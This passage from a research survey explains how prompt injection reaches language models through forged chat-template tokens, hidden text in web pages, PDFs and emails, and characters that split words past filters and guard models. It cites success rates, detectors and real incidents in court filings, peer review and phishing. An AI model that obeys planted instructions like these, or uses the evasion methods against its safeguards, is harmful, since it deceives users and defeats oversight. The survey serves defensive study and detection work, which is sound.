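For three of the models, the attack worked mainly because of the reserved number. Qwen3-8B, which writes out its reasoning before it acts, tended to accept the forged turn as real from its text alone. When the researchers turned the reasoning off, the attack's success rate fell to about 36% with ordinary tokens but rose slightly with control tokens.

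The markers that the setting misses also had an effect, though a smaller one. Forged tool results succeeded 9 to 20 percentage points more often with real control tokens than with the same text in ordinary tokens. They succeeded less often than forged system turns on every model Zhan and colleagues tested.

Yang and colleagues found a much smaller effect in one of their tests, where the forged turn was in a user's message and the system message stated only the task. Removing the control tokens lowered the success rate from 99.9% to 92.8%. But in that test the injected instruction worked 62% of the time with no markers at all, so the model showed little resistance even without control tokens. When they added a sentence telling the model to treat the user's message as data, the plain instruction succeeded on Llama-3.1-8B in only 4.1% of cases, and the forged turn in 98.3%. Removing the control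 tokens lowered the forged turn's rate to 50%. The two studies are compatible if a control token matters most when the model has some other reason to distrust the text.

### Escaping meant for web pages

Many applications build prompts with a templating engine, a program that inserts values into fixed text. This happens before the chat template and the tokeniser are applied, and it may alter markers by accident. Handlebars, a popular engine that Microsoft's Semantic Kernel uses for prompts, can insert a value in two ways. Double braces around a field's name "escape" the value, replacing characters that have a meaning in HTML with harmless codes. Triple braces insert it unchanged. The Handlebars documentation presents double braces as the safe default.

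Rashidi (2026), in *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts*, examined what this default does to forged turns. Escaping replaces angle brackets, so it breaks every marker that contains them. It ignores square brackets, colons and the # sign, which other formats use for the same purpose. Rashidi then tested four models on 16 scenarios, including summarising a document and sorting email, with an inserted instruction to abandon the task. GPT-4o mini shows the pattern most clearly:

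| Style of forged marker | Markers that survive escaping | Success, triple braces | Success, double braces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headings with # signs | All | 88% | 88% |
| Role names followed by a colon | All | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 2 format | A third | 33% | 0% |
| Llama 3 format | None | 56% | 12% |
| XML-style tags | None | 94% | 75% |
| ChatML, an early OpenAI format | None | 15% | 10% |
| No markers | Not applicable | 88% | 90% |

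Escaping helped only where it damaged the markers. The choice of model mattered far more. Across all styles, GPT-3.5 Turbo followed the instruction in 97% of trials with triple braces and 91% with double braces, while Claude Haiku 4.5 followed it in none.

Rashidi sent each prompt as a single user message to a hosted service, so the models probably received the markers as ordinary text. That explains how some styles could do worse than no markers. On a self-hosted model, an intact marker could become a real control token, and Rashidi expects escaping to matter more there.

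### Keeping text and control tokens apart

Escaping also alters harmless text. Handlebars replaces apostrophes and angle brackets with HTML codes, so the name O'Brien and the formula x < 5 both reach the model altered. Filters that target only the markers do less damage, but they still cause problems for anyone who needs to discuss markers, such as a programmer debugging a chat template.

Yang and colleagues measured this drawback with 200 tasks that asked models to copy, identify, count or redact markers in a block of text. With no filter, the models got only 8.5% right, partly because copying a closing marker ends the answer. Deleting the markers beforehand reduced the score to 2.2%. Replacing them with a placeholder raised it to 23.0%, and replacing them with full-width look-alikes raised it to 24.1%.

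Their own method, nameless tokenisation, scored 59.9%. It uses a copy of the tokeniser without the list of reserved strings, so no message can produce a control token. The software inserts the template's control tokens directly, by number. The result is identical to standard tokenisation on ordinary prompts, and every character of the message reaches the model. Zhan and colleagues arrived at nearly the same design and found that it changed no tokens in 545 harmless tool results.

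Zhan and colleagues warn against skipping the list by calling the tokeniser's merging step directly, because this also skips the preparation that comes before merging. The shortcut appears to work on the markers a developer would test, but it drops leading spaces, loses accents stored as separate characters and deletes emoji.

Both designs guarantee that text cannot become a control token, but not that a model will ignore text that resembles one. Zhan and colleagues let an attacker try more than a hundred substitute spellings that used only ordinary tokens. On held-out cases, the best came within 1.6 to 12.2 percentage points of the attack's success rate without the defence. In one test by Yang and colleagues, forged system turns succeeded 46.9% of the time with real control tokens and 68.0% without them, because without them the injected instruction stayed inside the user's own turn.

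## Hidden text in web pages, PDFs and images

A filter can look for tag characters and forged turn markers because they leave something unusual in the stored text. Text hidden by page layout consists of ordinary letters, and only its display commands are unusual. The best-known method is white text on a white background. *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* (Walsh, 2026) reports that website owners used it 25 years ago to influence search rankings. In March 2023, the researcher Mark Riedl added white text to a personal web page, and Microsoft's Bing chatbot then gave false information about Riedl. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025), a study of how to detect hidden text, gives this as the earliest known case of a hidden prompt in a document.

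### From a web page to plain text

A web page is a text file in HTML, a language whose tags mark headings, paragraphs, links and other elements. To display the page, a browser does three things:

1. It sorts the file into a tree of elements, each of which contains text or further elements.
2. It applies style rules, written in a language called CSS, that set each element's colour, size, position and visibility.
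3. It works out where everything goes and paints it, sometimes placing one element on top of another.

A simple text extractor collects the text from a web page's HTML tree and ignores the styles. Suppose a café's page has "We open at nine" in black and "Ask about the soup" in white on a white background. A visitor sees only the first sentence, but the extracted text contains both.

Murray lists other styles that have the same effect. The second sentence could be tiny, transparent, far off the edge of the page, behind a photograph, or in an element set not to display.

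Browsers don't display HTML comments, which are notes for programmers, and an extractor that collects only the page's text skips them. But a program that gives the model the raw HTML includes them. *CrackedPDFs* (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, 2026) cites research showing that comments can reach AI agents this way.

Many emails are also written in HTML. In October 2026 the security company Barracuda described phishing emails that contained a lure for the recipient and hidden instructions for the AI assistant that summarises the inbox. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports that comments and CSS were two of the four hiding methods Barracuda saw frequently. In one example, hidden text in an invoice email told the assistant to include an urgent task in its summary, which was to change a supplier's payment details. Barracuda did not say how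 widespread the campaign was.

### From a PDF to plain text

A page in a PDF is a list of drawing commands that set the font, size and colour, move to a point on the page, and draw characters identified by codes. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (Liu and Ming, 2026) explains that a viewer looks up each code in the font and draws the shape it finds, while a text extractor looks up the code in a different table, which gives a Unicode character. If that table is missing, the extractor tries to infer the character from the shape's internal name, and if that fails too, it treats the code itself as a code point.

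The second table exists so that people can search a document, copy from it or have it read aloud. The PDF standard does not require the two lookups to agree. Liu and Ming looked for places where they can differ and confirmed 25 "extraction gaps" in four families:

| Family | Gaps | Example | On the page | In the extract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced text | 3 | The font's table gives A for the code that draws R | R | A |
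| Hidden text | 11 | An invisible ending follows a visible code | LARK-27 | LARK-27XQ9 |
| Changed order | 3 | The file stores a two-column layout one column at a time | A B C D E F | A C E B D F |
| Font fallback | 8 | The table is missing and the shapes have misleading names | ABC | CAB |

The hidden-text family of gaps includes white, tiny, transparent, covered and off-page text. In the other fourteen gaps, everything in the document is visible, but the extracted text contains different words or puts them in a different order, so a filter that removes hidden text doesn't catch them.

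Extraction to a plain string also discards the colour, size and position that could show the text was hidden, so "Ask about the soup" looks like any other sentence. Thienpreecha and Subramanian therefore argue that a detector should examine the PDF before extraction.

### What reaches the model

Liu and Ming tested the 25 gaps on 16 PDF tools. Adobe Acrobat did best, with 9 gaps making the extracted text differ from the page. Pdfium, the PDF engine in Google's Chrome browser, did worst, with 22.

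They then put false statements or altered answers into the extracts of short documents and asked seven commercial services to summarise the documents or answer questions about them. They counted a gap as exposed if the service repeated the false content in at least one attempt, usually out of ten. For most exposed gaps, the service repeated it in at least eight attempts. In 1,260 control runs with the gaps removed, no service produced the false content.

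| Service | Gaps exposed through the API | Gaps exposed through web chat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 21 | 19 |
| Grok 4.2 | 17 | 18 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 17 | 14 |
| Qwen | 17 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15 | 19 |
| GLM-5.1 | 14 | 14 |
| Gemini 3 | 12 | 0 |

(The two figures for Qwen come from different models.)

The software that reads the PDF seems to matter more than the model. Three Claude models of different sizes exposed the same 15 gaps, while GPT-5.4 exposed 21 through OpenAI's API and 17 through Microsoft's Azure. Running a model on your own computer does not help, since Ollama and LM Studio, two popular programs for this, exposed 16 and 17 gaps respectively.

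Some services already filter hidden text, with mixed results. Kimi removed most stand-alone hidden paragraphs but often missed a few hidden characters at the end of a visible line, as in the LARK-27 example. A few characters are enough to change a price or a reference number.

These tests used false claims instead of commands, so they show whether a model accepts hidden text as part of the document, not whether it obeys hidden instructions.

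### The quiz with a sixth problem

A small experiment shows why accepting and obeying can be hard to tell apart. *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes two versions of an algebra quiz that looked identical on the page, each with five problems and an optional challenge. The second version also had text that appeared only in the extract, including a request for the AI to identify itself, a request involving a cryptographic signature, a line from the film *The Shining*, and a sixth problem, t² − 11t + 24 = 0.

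Howard gave each version to two AI assistants, Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and asked for a complete answer sheet. Neither added a problem when given the ordinary quiz, but both correctly solved the sixth problem in the altered quiz (t = 3 or t = 8). Neither carried out the signature request, repeated the film line or visibly identified itself.

Both assistants noticed the discrepancy. Claude noted on its answer sheet that the problem was not on the printed page and included it "for completeness". Codex wrote that it treated embedded notes to AI as content and not as instructions, then solved the problem. Its rule did not help because an algebra problem in a quiz is content, but becomes part of the task when someone asks for the quiz answers. The hidden text therefore added work without containing anything that looked like an attack.

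Howard ran each assistant once on each version, so the experiment doesn't measure how often they fail. The reader could at least tell from the answer sheets that there was an extra problem. A hidden claim would be harder to catch if an assistant included it in a summary without comment.

### Hidden text in court

In July 2026 Matthew Elliott, who was suing a medical company in Connecticut without a lawyer, filed two documents containing instructions in white, three-point type. The instructions told any AI model reading the documents to agree with Elliott and to treat an earlier ruling by the court's clerk as an error. Harris Beach Murtha's *The First Documented Prompt Injection Attack Aimed at a U.S. Court* (2026) reports that the judge, Walter Spader Jr., noticed odd stretches of white space while working through the case on paper.

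*Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the court uses no AI to process documents, so the instructions could not have influenced it, though the other side's lawyers might have used AI to summarise the filing. Elliott called the text an "audit" of the court's systems, but after the court issued a warning, Elliott hid more messages, including a link to a SpongeBob SquarePants video. On 6 August Spader withdrew Elliott's right to file electronically. Elliott must now bring every document to the clerk's office on paper, which has no text layer where instructions could be hidden.

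Spader found no earlier American decision on the subject and looked to a case in Brazil. Mintz's *AI Prompt Injections* (2026) explains that two lawyers there had used white text to tell a court's AI to review their petition but not challenge it. The AI flagged the text and the lawyers were fined about $16,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection*.

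### Hidden text in research papers

Some peer reviewers give papers to a chatbot, sometimes against the rules, and some authors have tried to exploit this. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) reports that a publisher retracted a biomechanics paper containing a hidden prompt for AI reviewers. It also reports that Nick Brown, who investigates research misconduct, found a similar prompt in a preprint by searching the PDF for the word "Ignore". The prompt was inside a figure, in tiny type that exactly matched the colour of the graph.

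*ChatGPT* (2025), a paper on attacks against AI reviewers, summarises an experiment by Keuper on 1,000 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. Prompts hidden in simple white text strongly pushed models towards very positive ratings, sometimes to perfect acceptance scores. Many of the models already tended to accept papers without the prompts, which left less room for the prompts to make a difference.

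Conference organisers have since used the same method to catch reviewers who use language models. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) received 24,661 submissions in 2026, according to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026). For each paper, the organisers picked two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and added hidden text telling any model to use both in its review (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, 2026). They acted only against reviewers who had agreed not to use a model.

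Because the phrases were chosen at random, an honest review is unlikely to contain both of a paper's phrases by accident. If a review contained 100 of the 170,000 listed phrases, the chance that both were among them would be about (100/170,000)², or one in three million. The organisers also checked every flagged review by hand, in case the reviewer had only mentioned the hidden text. They found violations in 795 reviews by 506 people, about 1% of all reviews, and rejected 497 papers that offenders had submitted. There were probably more violations, because the method was public for most of the review period and anyone who knew of it could easily avoid it.

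In tests before the submission deadline, most leading models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time. In Graves's test of invisible characters, models given no hint followed instructions far less often. The two tests differ in many ways, but part of the reason may be that ordinary letters need no decoding and models are unlikely to refuse a request to include two harmless phrases.

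Planted text can also harm innocent people. In 2026, NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, used hidden prompts in papers to catch AI-written peer reviews. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Sören Auer found one when he converted a paper from PDF to Word. He assumed that the authors had put it there and rejected the paper, then reversed his decision after finding a hidden prompt in a second paper.

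### Drawing the page and reading the picture

One proposed fix is to ignore the text layer. The service draws each page as an image, as a viewer would, and either gives the image to a model that accepts pictures or uses optical character recognition (OCR) software to turn the pictured letters back into text. White text on a white page and invisible characters disappear because they leave no mark in the image. Altered font tables have no effect because the software reads only the shapes of the letters.

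Liu and Ming consider this the strongest defence against mismatched PDFs if a service applies it consistently. It probably explains why Gemini's web chat exposed none of the 25 gaps in one-page documents. But when they put the same material at the end of longer documents, the protection lasted only up to a point:

| Pages in the document | Gaps exposed in Gemini's web chat |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 40 | 0 |
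| 80 | 0 |
| 120 | 21 |

The service appears to have switched from pictures to extracted text somewhere between 80 and 120 pages, perhaps to save money. The user got no notice of the switch.

OCR can also serve as a check on the extract. Murray's program, PhantomLint, does this for web pages and PDFs:

1. It divides the extract into blocks and finds the area of the page that each one occupies.
2. It looks for blocks that resemble known hidden prompts, such as requests for a positive review.
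3. It draws the area around each suspicious block as an image and applies OCR.
4. It compares the two sets of words.

The hidden words are those in the extracted block that OCR doesn't find in the same area. For the café's white sentence, "Ask about the soup", OCR finds nothing, so all four words are hidden. The area has to be small, because if the same four words also appeared in black elsewhere in it, OCR would find them and the comparison would show no hidden words.

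PhantomLint found the hidden prompt in all 113 real documents that Murray tested, most of them CVs and research papers. It also flagged three of the 3,257 papers accepted at ICML 2025 (about 0.09%), all false alarms. Murray found most of the 113 documents by searching for phrases like those on PhantomLint's own list, which makes the perfect detection score less impressive. Because of step 2, the program also never draws a block whose wording seems harmless, so it would probably have missed Howard's sixth problem.

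Checking every block would solve that problem but take longer, and the program is already slow. It averaged 68 seconds per ICML paper on a 2021 laptop. At that speed, checking all 24,661 submissions to ICML 2026 on one machine would take nearly three weeks.

### Checking the file without drawing it

A faster method is to check a PDF's commands for anything that could make the extracted text differ from the visible page. Liu and Ming built a scanner that does this in less than 0.3 seconds per document, while drawing the pages and applying OCR took more than 20 seconds on the same computer. The scanner flagged all 25 of their own examples, but they had written its rules with those examples in mind.

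The scanner's false alarm rate depends on the type of manipulation. In 4,722 ordinary academic papers, it flagged hidden text in 0.11%, replaced text in 0.02% and suspicious fonts in 6.81%. Many of those papers were made with LaTeX, a typesetting system that often leaves out a font's table of Unicode characters. Liu and Ming checked 30 of the font warnings by hand, and all were harmless. They recommend using the scanner to choose which documents need a full comparison, not to block documents.

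Thienpreecha and Subramanian trained a detector on both the PDF commands and the extracted text. They generated 29,322 one-page PDFs, a third of them with hidden instructions. On files it had not seen, the detector's F1 score was 0.960. F1 combines precision P, the share of flagged files that really contain an instruction, with recall R, the share of files with an instruction that the detector flags:

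F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

PromptGuard, a guard model that received only the extracted text, missed many of the instructions. A simple word-counting model that also received only the extracted text got a perfect score of 1, but further checks suggested that it had learned giveaways in the artificial files. Thienpreecha and Subramanian removed the giveaways they knew of from their own detector's input, and do not claim that its score would hold for real documents.

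### Where a picture can mislead

Rendering a page as an image brings the model's input closer to what a person sees, but lookalike characters can then fool the model too. If the name "pаypаl" contains Cyrillic letters, it looks the same as the genuine name in the image, and OCR set to English will probably return ordinary Latin letters, removing the only evidence that the name is false. The same substitution can cause a false alarm when the page's extracted text is compared with the OCR output, because the code points differ even though nothing is hidden. Two of PhantomLint's three false alarms came from OCR errors on letters outside the English alphabet.

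Comparing sets of words also misses changes in word order. In the two-column example, the extract and the page both contain A, B, C, D, E and F, so E \ O is empty. A price could move next to the wrong product without any word appearing or disappearing.

Faint text causes the opposite problem, because software can detect differences that people cannot see. Each pixel on a screen usually has a red, a green and a blue value from 0 to 255, and pure white is 255 for all three. Murray found that Tesseract, a common OCR program, could read letters with values of 254 on a pure white background. A person sees a blank page, but OCR returns the words, so the comparison finds nothing missing. A model that processes the image directly might read them too.

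PhantomLint reduces this risk by blurring low-contrast areas before it applies OCR. Blurring mixes each pixel with its neighbours, so thin, faint strokes fade into the background. The blur must be strong enough to remove text that people cannot see, but weak enough to keep pale grey print that they can. If the letters and the background are exactly the same white, the image contains no difference for any program to find, so Harris Beach Murtha overstates what OCR can do when it says that OCR picks up text whatever its colour.

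Text size matters as well as colour, because many services shrink large images before a model receives them. If the software replaces each four-by-four block of pixels with its average, a black line one pixel wide on a white background fills four of the sixteen pixels, and the block becomes light grey, with a value of 191. Small print can blur until the model can't read it, although a person can still read it by zooming in on the original. Small type causes trouble even at full size, and was the reason for PhantomLint's third false alarm.

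Shrinking an image can also make text appear that a person would not notice in the original. Some methods keep only one pixel from each block of sixteen, so someone who controls those pixels, about 6% of the original, can determine the whole smaller image. The detection rates above do not cover this case. A comparison can catch it only if it uses the image at the size the model receives, and a service that shows users a preview should show them that version too.

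## Filters that read the text differently from the model

A filter that checks input before a language model reads it starts from the same stored characters as the model, but cleans and splits them by its own rules. The filter may be a program that searches for particular words, or a guard model, which is a separate and usually smaller model that classifies input as acceptable or not. Both kinds can misjudge a message that the main model, or a person reading it, understands easily.

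A filter examines F(s), a form of the string s that can differ from T(s), the tokens the model receives. This difference can cause two mistakes. The filter can miss a word that is broken up in F(s) but that the model can still read from T(s). It can also approve text it never examined, because F(s) leaves out something that T(s) contains.

Deleting invisible characters is good practice, but hidden text still reaches the model if the filter deletes them only from its own copy of a message and forwards the original. If the original is "Hi" followed by a sentence in invisible tag characters, the filter approves "Hi" and the model also receives the hidden sentence. The model should get the same cleaned copy that the filter examined.

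### The phishing campaign that split "funding"

From February to May 2026, a phishing campaign used tag characters against the filters that protect people's inboxes. Microsoft found it while looking for something else. Kochavi and Wolstencroft (2026), in *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion*, explain that the company had written a search rule to find emails with hidden instructions for AI assistants. ("ASCII smuggling" is the usual name for hiding text in tag characters.)

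The first version of the rule flagged any message that contained a tag character. It repeatedly flagged ordinary emails, all of which contained the flag emoji of England, Scotland or Wales, because these emoji are partly made of tag characters. After Microsoft excluded the flags, most of the remaining hits came from email-security gateways, mailbox providers, and researchers testing or forwarding examples.

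On 8 February the rule matched about 21,000 messages. The next day it matched more than 1.3 million, and on 26 February the count peaked at 2.37 million. When the researchers looked at a sample, they found no instructions to an AI. The emails offered business loans and credit, and each had an invisible tag space, U+E0020, inside words such as "funding". The word normally takes seven bytes in UTF-8, and the tag space adds F3 A0 80 A0 after the third:

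| Reader | What it works from | Finds "funding"? |
|---|---|---|
| Person | The displayed word | Yes |
| Search for the exact word | "fun", tag space, "ding" | No |
| The same search after deleting tag characters | "funding" | Yes |
| Classifier with its own tokeniser | Perhaps "fun", some unfamiliar tokens and "ding" | Depends on its training |
| Text recognition on a picture of the email | The displayed word | Yes |

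About 150 sender domains accounted for most of the messages. Their names were built from a small set of words, as in digitalcapitalboost and yourlocfunding. The senders sent heavily on weekdays and almost nothing at weekends, which is typical of scheduled bulk mail. They used ActiveCampaign, a legitimate marketing service, so the emails came from servers with a good reputation. The heavy use of tag characters ended after 15 May, but the wider campaign had begun before the senders adopted them and continued afterwards.

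The disguise may not have achieved much. Microsoft reports that its protections caught more than 99% of the messages without depending on tag characters, using signals such as the reputation of the sender and the links. ActiveCampaign tested the technique on its own moderation system and said messages received the same verdict with or without the characters. Tag characters are also so rare in ordinary email that they made the campaign easier to find. Still, 1% of the messages on the peak day would be about 23,700, and a filter that relied only on exact words would have had little text it could match.

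Spammers had split words before, usually with more common characters. DShield's *A phishing with invisible characters in the subject line* describes a 2025 case that used soft hyphens, which appear only where a word breaks at the end of a line. The use of tag characters was new in 2026, and Microsoft attributes it to the attention these characters had received in AI security research.

These filters protected people, but a filter that protects a model can fail in the same way. If an invisible character interrupts the phrase it searches for, the filter finds nothing, while the model may still read the phrase, as the small models in Maddula's study usually did. Microsoft therefore advises removing invisible characters in both cases, before searching the text and again before an AI assistant takes in an email.

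### How one invisible character changes a verdict

The effect on classifiers is easiest to see in detectors that estimate whether a person or a language model wrote a text. Shill and Nandi (2026) tested nine of these detectors in *Attacking Only Half the Data*. They set each one to flag 1% of unaltered human documents, then inserted zero-width characters into both human and machine text. Earlier studies had mostly altered only the machine text, which hides the harm to human writers.

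Three of the detectors wrongly flagged human documents at these rates, on two public collections of text:

| Detector | RAID collection | DetectRL collection |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 98% | 100% |
| Log-rank | 81% | 100% |
| Binoculars | 62% | 31% |

The log-likelihood detector works by measuring how predictable a text is to a language model. For a text of n tokens, the score is

(1/n) × Σ ln P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁), summed over i = 1 to n.

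Machine text tends to score higher because models favour likely words. A recurring zero-width character is probably also easy to predict, so it would raise the average no matter who wrote the surrounding words.

The same zero-width characters that made the first detector flag nearly everything made a detector of another type miss all the machine text. This second detector was a classifier trained on examples of human and machine writing.

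Even a single method can give very different results depending on the language model it uses. Fast-DetectGPT, which uses language models to score text, flagged 2% of the altered human documents with GPT-Neo and 99.9% with a pair of Falcon models. The Falcon version was more accurate on unaltered text, so anyone choosing between the two with an ordinary accuracy test would have picked it.

Shill and Nandi cleaned the text by removing the zero-width characters, replacing look-alike characters and applying NFKC. This cut the log-likelihood detector's false-alarm rate from 98.5% to 1.0% and restored 97% of these documents byte for byte. In the other 3%, NFKC had changed characters that were in the original.

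Look-alike characters were harder to reverse. Shill and Nandi compared a table of 47 hand-picked pairs with the Unicode Consortium's full list of confusable characters. The full list removed 98.0% of the substituted characters and the small table 61.8%, but the small table did more to restore detection. The full list also raised false alarms on unaltered human text for four of the nine detectors. A likely reason is that it also rewrites ordinary letters, so "modern" becomes "rnodern" before it reaches the detector.

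The timing of the cleaning also matters. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) describes a detector whose developers at first cleaned both its training text and the text it had to judge. They got better results when they trained it on raw text and cleaned only the text it had to judge, because cleaning the training text had removed the examples of disguise it could learn from.

The same approach works for safety classifiers, at least against known disguises. In tests of *Baszta* (2026), a classifier for Polish, replacing letters with look-alikes changed 5.5% of its decisions, and cleaning the text first reduced this to zero. However, the developers wrote both the disguises and the program that removes them, and they warn that the tests did not measure how well the defence works against an attacker who adapts to it.

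### Guard models and altered text

Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025) found in *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails* that changes to characters made six guard systems, including products from Microsoft and Meta, worse at detecting prompt injections and jailbreaks.

Newer guards have the same weakness to varying degrees. Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026), in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, present a small guard for Russian and English and compare it with 34 others. For fifteen guards they give error rates on Russian requests in plain form and after eight kinds of alteration, including transliteration, random capitals and the wrong keyboard layout. (Someone who types the Russian for "hello", привет, without switching from the English layout gets "ghbdtn".) The table shows seven of the fifteen:

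| Guard | Harmful requests missed, plain | Harmful requests missed, altered | Harmless requests flagged, plain | Harmless requests flagged, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro | 5% | 13% | 2% | 13% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 8% | 15% | 3% | 5% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-Reason-8B | 10% | 21% | 3% | 3% |
| Nemotron-3.5-Content-Safety | 10% | 16% | 9% | 11% |
| PolyGuard-Qwen-Smol | 22% | 41% | 4% | 8% |
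| Llama-Guard-3-8B | 43% | 38% | 2% | 8% |
| Llama-Guard-4-12B | 38% | 16% | 7% | 24% |

Twelve of the fifteen guards missed more harmful requests after the alterations. The three exceptions, all from Meta's Llama Guard family, flagged more harmless requests as well. Llama-Guard-4-12B missed less than half as many harmful requests as before, but flagged nearly a quarter of the harmless ones, so it may have been reacting more to the odd spelling than to the meaning.

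The two columns for harmless requests are less comparable than the others because the plain set includes thousands of requests that have no altered version. In a separate test of HiveTraceGuard-Pro that used the same requests in both forms, altering them raised false alarms from 5.3% to 13.9% and misses from 4.1% to 12.3%.

Training on altered text helps, but a guard may learn only the particular alterations in its training examples. An earlier version of HiveTraceGuard-Pro missed 67.5% of harmful requests typed in the wrong keyboard layout. Its training examples had converted a few Cyrillic letters differently from the test. After the developers made the training conversion match the test and changed the mix of altered examples, the guard missed 12.5%.

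Oblakov and colleagues added training data to the guard in six rounds and changed the training method once. Versions that caught more disguised harmful text also tended to flag more disguised harmless text. All the versions had 0.6 billion parameters, so a larger guard might avoid this trade-off.

In *On the Geometric Limits of Transformer Defenses against Obfuscation Attacks*, Mashaido and Das (2026) studied classifiers that detect prompt injection. They found that even in classifiers that did well on standard measures, the vectors for some disguised attacks lay among those for clean prompts, and that larger models did not solve the problem.

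When a language model acts as the moderator, its operator can warn it that text may be disguised. *SinoGlyphBench* (2026) tests moderation of Chinese text in which characters have been split into their components, as when 好 ("good") is written as 女子. Telling one family of models to expect altered text raised accuracy on these cases from 67.0% to 78.0%.

*Broken-Token* (2025) proposes detecting disguised text by its average number of characters per token, which is low because a tokeniser cuts such text into many short pieces. With the toy tokeniser from earlier, "Hi" has two characters in one token, a ratio of 2. Adding a zero-width space in the middle makes it three characters in five tokens, a ratio of 0.6. Calculating the ratio takes almost no extra computation, since the text needs tokenising anyway. But tokenisers also cut some languages, such as Tamil, into very short pieces, so a threshold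 set for English would flag ordinary Tamil.

Retraining can also help against attacks that get a guard to judge the wrong part of its input. In *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (2026), a retrained guard let through about 1% of attacked inputs.

### Text that does not come through the chat box

A filter on the chat box examines what the user types, but an assistant also takes in text from elsewhere. Oblakov and colleagues state the limit plainly: an instruction in a retrieved document is outside their guard's scope if the application never shows the document to the guard. The main routes are:

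| Route | How the text reaches the model | Who can write it |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | A search or browsing tool fetches them | Anyone who can publish or comment on a page |
| Email and calendars | An assistant reads the user's inbox or diary | Anyone who knows the address |
| Files | The user uploads them, or an agent opens them | The author of the file |
| Issues in a code project | A coding agent reads reports and comments | Anyone the project allows to post |
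| Tool descriptions | The application adds them to the prompt | The supplier of the tool |
| Skill files | An agent loads them for a task | The author of the skill, or another agent |
| Memory | An assistant saves notes and reads them later | Indirectly, anyone whose text it has read |

Researchers have demonstrated attacks through many of these routes. TNW's *An AI hacking trick is now being used to split the word* mentions a hidden line in a Word document that could change the figures in a spreadsheet and copy itself into the next file, and a phishing email that got an agent to reveal the keys to a cloud account. The Hacker News (2026) reports that hidden instructions in a GitHub issue, a public report of a bug or request, could give an attacker control of the Copilot coding agent. Copilot processed the issue automatically, so nobody had to paste anything. Microsoft has since fixed the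 flaw.

An application can clean the text on these routes too, with little added delay. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026), a benchmark of injections in web text, found that Unicode normalisation added less than 0.5% to the response time and a fuller clean-up of fetched pages added 3.1%. Normalisation still missed some look-alike characters in passages marked as computer code, which the program left unchanged.

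Skill files are harder to police because the agent is supposed to obey them. Rehberger explains in a February 2026 post on Embrace The Red, the source of the Claude Code demonstration described earlier, that a skill reaches the model in two stages. Its name and description go into the system prompt from the start, and the rest follows when the agent uses the skill. An installed skill can therefore influence a model before anyone invokes it. Rehberger triggered tools through the description alone, though not reliably.

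People cannot see tag characters when they read a skill file, so Rehberger wrote a scanner that gives a serious warning when it finds more than ten tag characters in a row, or more than a hundred scattered invisible characters. The Welsh flag emoji does not trigger the first threshold because it contains only six tag characters. Rehberger had seen other skill scanners that did not check for hidden text.

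Agents that can create files can also write skills for themselves and other agents. Hidden text that one agent picks up from a web page could therefore become a standing instruction for another. An assistant's memory poses a similar risk because a saved note may return in a later conversation, after the page it came from is gone. The text does not pass through the chat box again in either case.

### Invisible characters in the answer

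A filter that handles only input does nothing about the model's output, and chatbots can write tag characters as well as read them.

Embrace The Red pointed out in January 2024 that this weakens a common safeguard, having a person approve what an AI system does. Someone might read a drafted email, find it harmless and send it without seeing a hidden sentence addressed to the recipient's assistant. The sender has checked D(s), but the recipient's assistant receives T(s). Copying an answer into a document or a second chatbot has the same effect.

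*STEGOGUARD-LM* (2026) tests protections against hidden messages in model output. Its sanitiser applies NFC normalisation, then removes four symbols used in the test messages and every character that Unicode classes as a format character. That class includes tag characters and direction controls, but also the non-joiner that Persian spelling needs and the joiner that holds compound emoji together. Variation selectors belong to a different Unicode class, so a rule based on format characters alone would miss all 256 of them.

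An output filter also has to wait for whole characters. Chat services usually show an answer as the model writes it, one token at a time. A tag character may be split across three or four tokens, and a filter that checks each token separately would miss it.

### What providers remove

Companies differ in what they filter, and some leave the job to their customers. GitHub has made the clearest public statement, saying in its documentation that it filters hidden characters out of issues and comments before Copilot's cloud agent receives them. It gives HTML comments as an example of what it removes but does not list the hidden characters. The agent also never receives comments from people who lack permission to change the project's code.

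Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells access to models that other companies build into their products. AWS's *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling* offers code that deletes tag characters, as well as settings that block any prompt or response containing them. Customers have to install the code or turn on the settings. Both have a small drawback, since deletion turns the Welsh flag emoji into a plain black flag and blocking may reject the whole message.

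Most of the evidence on the main chatbots comes from outside tests. Android Authority's *Google says it won't fix Gemini security flaw* (2025) reports that, in the FireTail study mentioned earlier, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek were vulnerable to instructions in tag characters, while ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude had protections.

| Product | Known handling of hidden text | Date of evidence |
|---|---|---|
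| GitHub Copilot cloud agent | Removes hidden characters and HTML comments | Current documentation |
| Microsoft Defender for Office 365 | Flags emails with tag characters, and also examines a picture of the message | September 2026 |
| AWS | Gives customers the means to delete or block tag characters | Undated post |
| Claude Code | Followed tag characters, then began to detect and refuse them | February 2026 |
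| ChatGPT and Copilot | Resisted tag characters in FireTail's test | October 2025 |
| Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek | Susceptible to tag characters in FireTail's test | October 2025 |

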